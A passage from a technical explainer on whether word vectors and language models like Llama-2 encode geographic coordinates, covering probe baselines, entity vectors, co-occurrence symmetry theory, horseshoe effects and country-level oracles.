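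The population result is less certain. Louwerse and Zwaan found that the number of times a newspaper mentions a city correlates with the city's population at 0.61 to 0.85, so raw word counts contain information about population. Liétard and colleagues found that Word2Vec predicted city population much better than a probe trained on shuffled targets. With only 272 cities, a weak signal is easy to miss, and Barenholtz says that a score near zero doesn't prove that the vectors lack the information.

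The second version uses Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places, split and scoring. Most of the place names have several words, so Barenholtz averages the vectors of the words in each name. R², averaged over latitude and longitude, is 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText, compared with 0.87 for Llama-2-7B in the same study.

These scores cover only places whose names contain at least one word with a vector, which is 85% of the list for GloVe and 92% for fastText. Names that include a state or province also help the baseline somewhat, since the average for "Iowa's Dallas County" can include the vector for "Iowa". Llama-2 has the same advantage because its input contains the same words.

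Measured by R², averaged word vectors recover between just over half and about two-thirds as much as Llama-2-7B. They compare less favourably when the error is measured in degrees. When Barenholtz split the places at random, the GloVe probe's median error was 12 degrees of latitude and 34 degrees of longitude, compared with 3 and 8 degrees for Llama-2-7B. Twelve degrees of latitude is about 1,300 km, roughly the distance from London to Madrid.

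### Why the score fell

Latitude R² fell from 0.71 in the first version to 0.47 for GloVe in the second. Barenholtz doesn't explain the drop. The likely causes are differences in the lists of places and in how the names are turned into vectors. The number of training places can't be the reason, since it rose from fewer than 300 to tens of thousands, which should make a probe better.

The first list consisted of cities, and Barenholtz filtered it by hand for names that the embeddings covered, which he acknowledges in the first version may have favoured easy cases. The vector for "Nairobi" comes from sentences about Nairobi. Gurnee and Tegmark's list also includes lakes, islands, railway stations and churches, and averaging the vectors for the words in "St. Peter's Basilica" may show that the place is a large Catholic church but not that it is in Rome. The list also has many more obscure places,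 and the words in their names appear in fewer sentences or have other common meanings.

R² also depends on how widely the places are spread. An error of 10 degrees lowers R² more on a list concentrated in the middle latitudes than on one that runs from Helsinki to Cape Town. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure a loss of information from the same vectors, and 0.71 should not be compared with Llama-2's 0.87 or 0.88. Only the second version compares the two systems on the same places.

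### Which words carry the signal

A probe's coefficients don't show which associations it relies on, so in the first version Barenholtz looked for words whose association with a city's name varied with the city's temperature. "Dengue" and "tropical" were more strongly associated with hot cities, and "skiing" and "chemist" with cool ones. Mosquitoes spread dengue in warm countries, so a city whose vector is close to "dengue" is probably not far from the equator, even if no text gives its latitude. "Chemist", the ordinary British word for a pharmacist, has less to do with the weather. British spellings also carry some of the signal, presumably because they are more common in writing about some parts of the world than others.

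To test which of these associations a probe uses, Barenholtz removed the variation associated with particular groups of words from the place vectors. For country names, the procedure finds the main directions along which the vectors of many country names vary, then subtracts every place vector's component along those directions. The place names stay the same, but their vectors no longer differ in the main ways that country names do. Barenholtz then refit the probe and measured how far R² fell.

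In the first version, the effect was large. Removing the 20 country-name directions hurt the probe far more than any of 100 random removals of the same size. Removing climate words lowered the R² for temperature from 0.47 to −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Longitude depended noticeably only on country names. When Barenholtz removed six groups of words together, which took out 105 of the 300 dimensions, the R² for latitude fell from 0.71 to 0.27. Removing 105 random dimensions lowered it by only 0.05.

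The second version repeats the removals on Gurnee and Tegmark's places with a stricter control than random directions, most of which have nothing to do with place names. For each group of words, Barenholtz draws 200 random sets of the same size, matched on word frequency, whether the words usually begin with a capital letter, and vector length. The removals use GloVe, whose latitude R² is 0.47 before any removal.

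| Words removed | Directions removed | Fall in latitude R² | Average fall for matched random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country names | 20 | 0.095 | 0.032 |
| Regions and continents | 18 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| Climate and weather | 19 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Culture and language | 20 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Compass directions | 9 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Economic terms | 19 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Country names still matter most, and removing country, region or climate words lowers the scores more than removing random words does. But removing country names now lowers the latitude score by only a fifth. The first version concluded that country, climate and region words contain most of the geographic signal. In the second, most of the signal remains after each removal and isn't confined to these groups of words.

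The probe hardly depends on compass words either. Gatti and colleagues could get a rough direction from "North" and "South", but a probe with 300 coefficients and thousands of training places can use many other associations, including the names of rivers, foods, languages and football clubs. Explaining why so many unrelated words correlate with latitude requires a mathematical account of how places share vocabulary.

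### The language model's own static vectors

GloVe and Llama-2 differ in their training text, the length of their vectors, and whether they use context. A baseline taken from inside the language model avoids the first two differences. Before its first layer, a language model looks up each token's vector in a fixed table, so a token has the same vector in every sentence. These vectors are effectively static embeddings, and Barenholtz uses them in two ways.

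The simpler baseline is the layer 0 activation for the last token of the name, before any layer has processed it. If "County" is a single token, "Dallas County" and "Orange County" have the same activation at layer 0. The alternative is to average the embeddings of all the tokens in the name, as Barenholtz does with GloVe vectors. This average includes "Dallas" without using context.

The choice of baseline affects how to read Gurnee and Tegmark's layer-by-layer results, in which the score climbs over the first half of the network. Part of that climb must come from the model combining the earlier tokens of the name at the last one, since the last token alone may carry no information about the place. Averaging the tokens' input vectors also combines them, though crudely, so improvement over that average measures the layers' contribution better than improvement over layer 0 does. It still includes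 some ordinary processing, such as recognising that the three or four fragments of a rare name belong to one town.

### One vector for each place

In the first version, Barenholtz suggested three reasons why language models might beat word vectors without having a different kind of representation: more training text, longer vectors, and context that separates Paris in France from Paris Hilton. Barenholtz compressed the activations and found that vector length mattered little. The second version tests the effect of separating the meanings of a name.

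A GloVe vector for "Paris" mixes the French capital with the celebrity, the town in Texas and the prince of Troy, while an entity vector represents only one of them. Barenholtz used entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a toolkit that learns vectors for words and Wikipedia articles. The set he used was trained on the English Wikipedia of April 2018 and covers 89% of Gurnee and Tegmark's places. Each vector has 300 numbers and, like GloVe's, doesn't change with context.

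Entity vectors reach an R² of 0.79 on coordinates, the same as Pythia-2.8B. The comparison uses only places that have an entity vector, which are easier for every system, judging by the R² scores for latitude and longitude. Entity vectors also match Llama-2-7B on the year in which historical figures died.

| System | Places with an entity vector | Places without one |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.28 |
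| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.34 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.71 |

On the easier places, fastText averages about 0.60 and Llama-2-7B about 0.90. Entity vectors score 0.79, which is nearly two-thirds of the way from fastText to Llama-2-7B. Knowing which place a name refers to and having a vector trained on text about that place are therefore enough to explain a large part of Llama-2-7B's advantage over averaged word vectors.

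### The same R² with twice the error

The entity vectors and Pythia have equal R², but the entity vectors locate places less accurately. The entity probe's median error is 2,448 km, about the distance from London to Athens, compared with 1,192 km for Pythia-2.8B and 758 km for Llama-2-7B.

R² and median error can disagree because R² squares each error before summing, so a few huge misses can outweigh many accurate predictions. Suppose one system misses each of ten places by 20 degrees, and another misses nine of them by 10 degrees and the tenth by 56 degrees. Their squared errors add up to 4,000 and 4,036, so their R² is practically the same, but the second system's median error is half the first's.

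Pythia's errors seem to follow the second pattern, with most predictions fairly close and a minority very far off. Confusion between places with the same name would produce such errors. Pythia's input is only the name, so if it confuses Birmingham, Alabama, with Birmingham, England, the predicted location is on the wrong side of the Atlantic. Entity vectors can't cause this confusion because each represents a single place, but predictions from them are typically less precise.

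Unlike distance, R² also doesn't account for the Earth's shape. One degree of longitude is about 111 km at the equator but only half as much at the latitude of Helsinki, and R² treats the two alike. It also counts a prediction of 179 degrees west for a place at 179 degrees east as an error of 358 degrees, although the two are only 2 degrees apart. A study that reports only R² can therefore make two systems look equivalent when one locates places much more accurately. In Barenholtz's study, Pythia-2.8B and entity vectors both score 0.79, but Pythia-2.8B has a lower median error.

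### How fair is the entity baseline?

One advantage an entity vector has over a language model is that the researcher looks it up under the correct identity. The language model must identify the entity from a string of tokens, with no surrounding sentence to help. People expect language models to resolve such references, so the entity baseline leaves out part of the ability it is supposed to explain.

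The second advantage is the training text. Wikipedia2Vec learned from English Wikipedia, which has a popular article on each of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places. A town's country and region usually appear in the first sentence or two of its article. Few other sources are as dense in geography, and human editors have linked many of the names to the right article.

Pythia, however, learned from about a hundred times as much text as English Wikipedia, which has roughly 2.5 billion words. Fixed vectors of 300 numbers, trained on a small but well-chosen body of text, can match the R² of a language model with 2.8 billion weights. A score of 0.79 therefore requires nothing beyond what fixed associations can provide, though Pythia may still reach its score differently.

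The entity-vector baseline hasn't matched the strongest results. Llama-2-7B, the largest language model Barenholtz tested, has a higher R² and a median distance error less than a third as large. Barenholtz says that larger models may contain more than associations of this kind and that researchers should test them against the same static vectors.

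## Why do word statistics contain a map?

Barenholtz could remove country names, climate words or compass words from GloVe vectors and still predict latitude, so the map does not depend on any single kind of word. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They assume that how often two place names appear together depends only on the distance between the places, and falls as that distance grows. The strongest patterns in a table of these counts are then waves that vary gradually across the map. Word embeddings store the strongest patterns, and a linear probe can add the waves together to get latitude and longitude.

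### Four towns around a lake

In a simple example, four towns, A, B, C and D, lie in that order around a lake, equally far apart. In text, each town has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to each neighbour and 0.2 to the town on the opposite shore.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

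The table contains no coordinates. Its eigenvectors are patterns of values, one per town, that change only in size when multiplied by the table. The eigenvalue is the factor by which the size changes. For example, multiplying the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) by the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.8, and the other rows give 0, −0.8 and 0. The result is the original pattern times 0.8, so the eigenvalue is 0.8.

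| Pattern over A, B, C, D | Eigenvalue | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | nothing |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 | A from C |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 | B from D |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | each town from its neighbours |

We turn the patterns into vectors for the towns by scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The middle pair then puts A at (0.63, 0), B at (0, 0.63), C at (−0.63, 0) and D at (0, −0.63). These are the corners of a square, in the right order around the lake. If the real towns are 10 km from the middle of the lake, a linear probe can convert these coordinates to kilometres just by multiplying by about 16. Any rotation of the square fits the table equally well, because the two patterns have equal eigenvalues.

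The square appears only because similarity falls with distance. If every pair of towns had a similarity of 0.4, the eigenvalues would be 2.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. No two patterns would stand out, and the towns would all be equally far from one another. If opposite towns had a similarity of 0.5 and neighbours only 0.2, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.1, and the pair would have eigenvalues of 0.5. The most prominent structure would then be a zigzag.

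### From word counts to vectors

For real words, the similarities come from counts. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i in a text, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j near each other. Karkada and colleagues work with the table **M**, whose entries are

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

The product PᵢPⱼ is how often the two words would appear together if they were unrelated. Words that appear together twice that often get an entry of 0.67, close to the logarithm of 2 (0.69). Unrelated words get 0, and all entries lie between −2 and 2. Without the correction for PᵢPⱼ, the largest entries would belong to the most common words.

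Karkada and other colleagues had shown in 2025 that training Word2Vec approximately amounts to finding vectors **W** that minimise ‖**WW**ᵀ − **M**‖², so that the dot product of two words' vectors is as close as possible to their entry in **M**. With *d* numbers per word, the best solution uses the *d* eigenvectors of **M** with the largest positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, which is the same method that produced the square of towns.

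### Why the patterns are waves

Karkada and colleagues assume what they call translation symmetry:

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × (a function of the distance between i and j)

Mᵢⱼ is therefore also a function of distance alone, written C. Under this assumption, January and April appear together as often as June and September do, after adjusting for each month's frequency. Two towns 100 km apart in Ohio are as closely associated as two towns 100 km apart in Oregon.

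Now place the words at equal intervals on a ring, and let the pattern be a wave, with the value e^(ikx) at position x. Multiplying this wave by **M** gives, at the position xⱼ,

Σᵢ C(xᵢ − xⱼ) e^(ikxᵢ) = e^(ikxⱼ) × Σₐ C(a) e^(ika)

where a is the displacement xᵢ − xⱼ. The sum on the right runs over the same displacements wherever xⱼ is, so it is a single number. Multiplication has returned the same wave times a constant, which makes the wave an eigenvector. The constant is its eigenvalue λ, and it measures how strongly that frequency is present in C. This is the Fourier result, and it also holds for a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges join. The vector for the word at position x is

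√(2/*n*) × (√λ₁ cos k₁x, √λ₁ sin k₁x, √λ₂ cos k₂x, √λ₂ sin k₂x, …)

where *n* is the number of words. In the lake example, (1, 0, −1, 0) is a cosine that goes through one cycle around the lake, and (0, 1, 0, −1) is the matching sine.

Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues when similarity declines smoothly with distance. A place and its neighbours have nearly the same value in a slow wave, so their contributions add up, whereas in a fast wave those contributions partly cancel. If C falls off exponentially over a distance σ, the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency k approaches 2σ/(1 + σ²k²) as the number of words grows. For fast waves, doubling the frequency divides the eigenvalue by about four.

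### From waves to degrees

Latitude is not a wave. It increases steadily from south to north, so a probe has to build a straight line out of curves. On an interval from −1 to 1, the recipe is

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first wave accounts for 61% of the variance in x, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. A linear probe can use exactly these weights as its coefficients.

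Let *r* be the number of principal components the probe may use, starting with the strongest, and let D be the number of dimensions of the underlying space, which is 1 for dates and 2 for a map. Let ε² be the squared error as a share of the variance, so that R² = 1 − ε². Karkada and colleagues prove that with a large number of evenly spaced words on a ring or a grid with joined edges, and slower waves always stronger than faster ones, some linear probe achieves

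ε² ≤ (6/π²) / ((*r*/V)^(1/D) − √D/2)

where V is 2 for dates and π for a map. For large *r*, this upper limit is proportional to *r*^(−1/D).

| Components used (*r*) | Largest possible ε² for dates | Largest possible ε² for a map |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4% | 33% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.12% | 3.5% |

A map needs many more components because a surface has waves running in every direction. Only waves running exactly north–south help with latitude, but many of the strongest components run east–west or diagonally.

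The limit is also pessimistic for spaces with ends. A coordinate on a ring jumps from 1 to −1 where the ends meet, and reproducing that jump takes many fast waves. A timeline has no such jump, and its slowest wave rises along most of its length. If co-occurrence falls off over half the length of the timeline (σ = 1), that wave alone explains 95% of the variance in position.

One slow wave also puts most items in roughly the right order, and the probe needs the faster waves mainly to correct the spacing between them. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that rank correlation rose much faster than R² as they added components.

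### Years, months and states

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in the November 2023 English Wikipedia, which came to 2.72 billion words after cleaning, and kept the 25,000 most frequent words. They computed their word embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of **M**, without running Word2Vec. Their results for word embeddings therefore test whether real text has the symmetry, but not whether training finds the eigenvectors.

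For months and years, the symmetry holds well. How often two months appear together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, and an exponential curve fits the decline, except where a month is paired with itself. The vectors for the months form a circle, and those for the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years don't follow the same pattern as the others.

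The researchers also used the years to test the error law. They fitted probes without a penalty to 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020, tested them on 60 others, and repeated this 100 times for each number of components *r*. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. The test error rose sharply when *r* reached 60, the number of training years, and a ridge penalty removed this peak. They did not run the equivalent test for places, so the slower rate for maps has been proved but not measured.

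Their evidence on places comes from the 48 contiguous US states. The states aren't evenly spaced, so no formula gives their eigenvectors. The researchers instead filled a table with 10 × exp(−distance/20), where distance is measured in degrees between the centres of two states, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. They then coloured maps of the country by the values of each strong eigenvector and compared them with the same maps for three learned systems: their own word embeddings, EmbeddingGemma (a Google model that converts texts to vectors) and Gemma 2 2B (a small language model Google released in 2024). In all of them, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the country, and in similar ways.

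This agreement is weaker evidence than the results for dates. The researchers judged the similarity of the maps by eye. They also chose the 10 and the 20 by eye, although the 10 doesn't affect the eigenvectors and they report that the 20 has little effect on them. They left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. Their prompt for both Google models began "The location of the US state", which may have made geography more prominent than it would be in ordinary text.

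### The months without each other

Months could form a circle simply because people write phrases such as "from March to May". To test this, Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of **M** to zero, as if the months had no tendency to appear together. They edited the table and not the text, so the months kept their associations with all the other words. In embeddings of 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The similarities between their vectors also closely matched the entries that the researchers had deleted. (They left "May" out when choosing the plane to plot, because the word has other meanings.)

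The missing information came from words such as "ski", which appears more often with December than with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. The reconstruction improved as the researchers added more words, and it improved faster with seasonal words than with random ones.

The lake example shows how this happens if each town also has a newspaper. A newspaper has a similarity of 1 to itself and its own town, 0.5 to the neighbouring towns and their newspapers, and 0.2 to the opposite ones. If all the similarities among the towns are set to zero, including each town's similarity to itself, the eight-by-eight table still has a pair of patterns that put the towns at the corners of a square. The pair now has eigenvalues of 1.29, and the square is about two-thirds of its original size.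 To reproduce the zeros exactly, an embedding would also need a weaker pair, with eigenvalues of −0.49, which cancels the square. An embedding with few dimensions leaves out the weaker pair, so the square remains.

Karkada and colleagues explain the general case with a latent variable, meaning a quantity that affects the text without appearing in the table. For the months, it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a season tᵢ when it is most common, and its probability at other times is

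P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and declines on both sides. If the season is the only thing connecting two words, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K measures how much the seasons of the two words overlap. K depends only on the time between tᵢ and tⱼ, so translation symmetry now follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed.

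The robustness follows from the same model. Every seasonal word adds to the yearly wave, so the wave's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The deletion changes only 12 × 12 entries, each by at most 2, so it can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24, however many seasonal words there are. Karkada and colleagues prove that the deletion's effect on the embeddings vanishes as the vocabulary grows.

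They suggest that geography works in the same way, although they ran the deletion test only on months. Latitude would then be the latent variable behind "dengue", "skiing", the names of rivers and thousands of other words. This would explain why removing country names lowered the latitude score of Barenholtz's GloVe probe by only a fifth.

### Where the proofs stop

The theorems cover evenly spaced words on rings, lines, and grids with joined edges, though the result for lines also requires an exponential decline. They apply to embeddings built from **M** if **M** has the symmetry. The simplest version requires **M** to have no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues avoid this requirement by making a weaker assumption. In practice, the theorems predict the waves' frequencies and relative sizes well, but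 usually not their absolute size.

None of the theorems is about transformers. The evidence that Gemma's activations have the same geometry is that they look similar, and a language model can also do things that fixed vectors can't, such as adjust a word's representation to its context. "May" was out of place on Gemma's circle at every layer when the prompt was only the month's name, but the distortion faded from layer to layer when the prompt was "The month of the year is May".

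Places probably also break the symmetry more than months do. Two towns 50 km apart probably share fewer words if a national border separates them, and English text covers some countries in far more detail than others. How much the eigenvectors change depends on the size of these breaks, and older research on votes shows the effect of a large one.

### Horseshoes in voting records

Statisticians found the same waves long before anyone probed a language model. When they apply multidimensional scaling to items that lie along a single line, the items often form a horseshoe-shaped curve. David Kendall described the effect in 1970 while trying to put archaeological finds in order, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. Ecologists found it in a table showing which ecological factors were present or absent in 10 km squares across Belgium. The hidden line in that data closely followed altitude.

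Diaconis, Goel and Holmes worked out why in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), using the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. The distance between two members was roughly the share of 669 votes on which they disagreed. Because small distances are more reliable than large ones, the researchers converted each distance d to 1 − exp(−d), which shrinks the differences between large distances.

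If the members of one party are evenly spaced from left to right, the strongest pattern after this conversion is a sine wave that completes a little over half a cycle from one end of the party to the other. The next strongest is a cosine wave that completes about one cycle. Plotting one against the other gives the horseshoe. The two frequencies come from the same equations that Karkada and colleagues derived for calendar years, with σ equal to the length of the line. The curve of the years in Wikipedia is therefore also a horseshoe, and its second dimension is a faster wave along the same timeline, not a second property of years.

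Votes from the whole House produced two horseshoes, one for each party. Diaconis and colleagues reproduced this with a model that puts the parties on separate lines and makes every Democrat equally distant from every Republican. The strongest pattern in the model only separates the parties, and two weaker patterns order the members within each party. In the real votes, the eigenvalue for the party split was 0.132, compared with 0.008 and 0.006 for the next two patterns. If the words used about places differ as sharply between countries as votes do between parties, the strongest patterns in a place embedding will mostly identify the country, and positions within countries will be much fainter.

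### Waves in genetic maps

Geneticists argued for longer about what such waves mean. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and others mapped the principal components of human genetic variation across Europe and interpreted the gradients as traces of ancient migrations. As *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts, Novembre and Stephens showed in 2008 that similar gradients can appear without any such migration. It is enough that people mostly have children with others who live nearby. Genetic similarity then declines with distance, which gives genetic data the same translation symmetry as word statistics.

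An actual migration can be just as misleading. When Olivier François and colleagues simulated the spread of farming across Europe, the main gradient often ran at right angles to the direction the farmers had moved. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation in Population Genetic Data* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) therefore introduced a version of principal component analysis that models the decline of similarity with distance separately, so that this decline doesn't obscure signs of real events.

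The same caution applies to language models. Slow waves over a map show that activations become less similar with distance, but many processes produce this pattern.

### Transformers that memorise a graph

The maps so far came from tables that already contained similarities between distant items. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) removed those similarities. They trained transformers on graphs (sets of nodes joined by links) and gave them only the links. For each node, the model had to name a neighboring node, so nodes several steps apart never appeared together.

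Their main graphs have up to 50,000 nodes, arranged in many separate paths of equal length that start from one central node. After the model was trained on the links alone, its vector for the last node of a path was closer to its vector for the first node of that path than to its vectors for the first nodes of other paths, so it had combined separate links into something like distance. On small graphs, including rings and grids, the vectors formed recognisable layouts that resembled the top eigenvectors of the table of links.

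Links can contain information about distances because multiplying the table of links by itself counts two-step routes, and multiplying the result by the original table counts three-step routes. Each multiplication keeps the same eigenvectors but makes those with the largest eigenvalues more dominant. The strongest patterns in a table of direct neighbours are therefore also the strongest patterns in which items can reach each other over long distances.

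Links alone can also produce the zigzag from the lake example. If neighbouring towns get a 1 and everything else gets a 0, the eigenvalues are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the zigzag's eigenvalue is −2. Some of the trained models put adjacent nodes far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. This zigzag usually disappeared when the researchers linked each node to itself. For the four towns, adding these links changes the eigenvalues to 3, 1, 1 and −1, which strengthens the square and weakens the zigzag.

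Noroozizadeh and colleagues find it puzzling that the transformers learn a layout at all. A transformer could instead store the links as a lookup table, with random vectors for the nodes. On small graphs, it learns the table in two training steps but needs about 100 to learn the layout. On sparse graphs, the table takes up no more room than the layout, or at most about twice as much. When the researchers froze the node vectors at their random starting values, the same networks learned the table easily.

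A much simpler two-layer network, modelled on the Node2Vec method, also converged on a few top eigenvectors, even when its vectors had room for many more. Noroozizadeh and colleagues partly explain why, but leave the question open for deeper networks. The simpler network also produced cleaner layouts than the transformer. The researchers suspect that a transformer stores the same geometry mixed with some of the lookup table. If so, an orderly map would not indicate a more sophisticated system.

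### A grid built inside a prompt

A language model can also form a layout without further training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" to the positions of a 4-by-4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, wrote down the word at each step, and gave the sequence to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024. For each word, they averaged the activations from its occurrences among the last 50 words. When the sequence was long enough, the first two principal components of these averages reproduced the grid. When they arranged words in a ring instead and gave the model pairs of neighbours, the result was a ring.

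They measured the change with the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖²

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 if not, and **h**ᵢ is the average activation for word i. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It fell as the sequence grew, and shortly after it reached its minimum, the model became much better at continuing the walk with a permitted word. The energy would also be low if all the words had the same activation, so *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) adds a second measure, distance correlation, which rises as the layout comes to match the grid. It replicates the effect, but in some combinations of model and layout the structure appears early and then deteriorates.

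The new layout doesn't necessarily replace what the model learned in training. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the days in their normal order, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth.

The grids were also uneven, wider in the middle than at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to frequency, because a random walk visits the middle of a grid more often. Karkada and colleagues find a similar distortion in the eigenvectors of a grid with open edges, where frequency has no effect. They suggest that the model computes the co-occurrence statistics of the prompt and does something like factorising them. A prompt in which every word appears equally often would help decide between these two explanations, because only the second implies that the edges would still be distorted.

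Some of the grid may have an even simpler cause. In a transformer, the activation for a word can include information from the words before it, and on a random walk those words are always nearby on the grid. Suppose the four towns around the lake start with unrelated vectors of length 1, and we add half of each neighbour's original vector to each town's vector. The similarities become 1.5 for a town with itself, 1 for neighbours and 0.5 for opposite towns. The eigenvalues are 4, 1, 1 and 0, and the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 again place the towns at the corners of a square. Blending each word with the words just before it could therefore produce a map even if the model never computes a layout. This blending would not by itself explain why Llama gets better at continuing the walk.

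## Does a language model encode coordinates, or only which country a place is in?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own result. A probe can produce a good world map from one yes-or-no feature per country, and they expected Llama-2 to have such features. Unlike the explanations so far, this objection doesn't depend on nearby places resembling each other.

Take nine towns, with latitudes rounded to whole degrees (negative numbers are south of the equator).

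| Country | Towns | Average latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oslo 60, Bergen 60, Trondheim 63 | 61 |
| Italy | Milan 45, Rome 42, Cagliari 39 | 42 |
| Kenya | Marsabit 2, Nairobi −1, Mombasa −4 | −1 |

Suppose the activation is (1, 0, 0) for every Norwegian town, (0, 1, 0) for every Italian one and (0, 0, 1) for every Kenyan one. If the probe's training towns have the same average latitude in each country as these nine towns, its coefficients are those averages: 61, 42 and −1. Its squared errors on the nine towns add up to 42. The squared differences between the towns' latitudes and the overall mean of 34 add up to 6,096, so R² is 1 − 42/6,096 = 0.993.

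These activations don't encode that Norway is north of Italy, and swapping the two countries' codes before training would not make the probe less accurate. They also don't distinguish Milan from Cagliari, which is six degrees further south.

### An oracle that receives only the country

Barenholtz tested this idea on the real list of places with a group oracle, which puts each place at its true country's average position. The oracle's R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Llama-2-70B, the best model in Gurnee and Tegmark's study, scored 0.91.

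The oracle is given each place's country, while a language model has to work it out from the name, so the oracle isn't a competitor in the way that word vectors are. It shows how little we can learn from R² about positions within countries. About 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude lies between countries, so even a perfect ordering of the places within every country could add only the remaining 4% and 3%.

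Barenholtz therefore also measured the within-group correlation. For each test place, he subtracted the country's average latitude from the true latitude, and the country's average prediction from the predicted latitude. He then correlated the two sets of differences. The country oracle scores 0 on this measure because it gives every place in a country the same answer. Each cell below gives latitude, then longitude.

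| System | R² | Correlation within continents | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country oracle | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0 / 0 |

Llama-2-7B orders places within continents far better than GloVe does, but the oracle does better still, so recognising each place's country would be enough to explain Llama-2-7B's result. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's correlations are reliably higher than GloVe's but still low. Their squares account for 12% of the variance in latitude and 5% in longitude.

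Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removed all predicted differences between places in the same country, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so those differences had added more error than information. The rounded scores imply that the predictions scatter roughly one and a half times as widely within countries as the places do. Uncertainty about the country is a likely cause. If the activation for a Canadian town looks partly British, the probe will put the town between the two countries, in the Atlantic.

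The amount of text about a country matters slightly too. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) probed the same places in many models, most of them much smaller than Llama-2. For the Pythia models, they counted country names in a sample of the training text. Errors were somewhat smaller for places in countries whose names appeared more often, except in the smallest model, where the correlation was not significant. The population of a place made no difference. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were more unequal between countries. The list of places leans towards the English-speaking world, so the countries named most often in the text probably also give the probe more training examples.

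Barenholtz ran the same test on the death years of historical figures, where an oracle given the century has an R² of 1.00. This is less informative than the result for countries, because the figures span nearly 2,800 years and the century fixes a date to within 100 years. Within centuries, no system's correlation is above 0.14.

### Removing the country from the activations

The low correlations within countries seem to show that Llama-2-7B has little beyond the country. Another of Barenholtz's experiments points the other way.

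Removing the part of the activations that static word vectors could predict reduced their variance by at most a third, but it lowered Llama-2-7B's R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the vectors and the coordinate. But word vectors also encode which country a place is in, so the drop may show only that both the vectors and the model identify countries.

Barenholtz therefore removed the country information from the activations directly. He represented each place's country as a list of zeros with a single 1, predicted the activations from these lists by ridge regression, and subtracted the predictions. In effect, this subtracts the country's average activation from each place's activation. A new probe fitted to what was left had an R² of at most 0.01, but its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23 before the removal.

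A small example shows how removing information can improve the ordering. Two countries are centred on 10 and 50 degrees north. Each has four towns, two of them 2 degrees north of the centre and two of them 2 degrees south. The activation for a town holds two numbers:

- The first is the latitude of the country's centre, but with an error of 5 degrees. In each pair of towns at the same latitude, it is 5 too high for one and 5 too low for the other.
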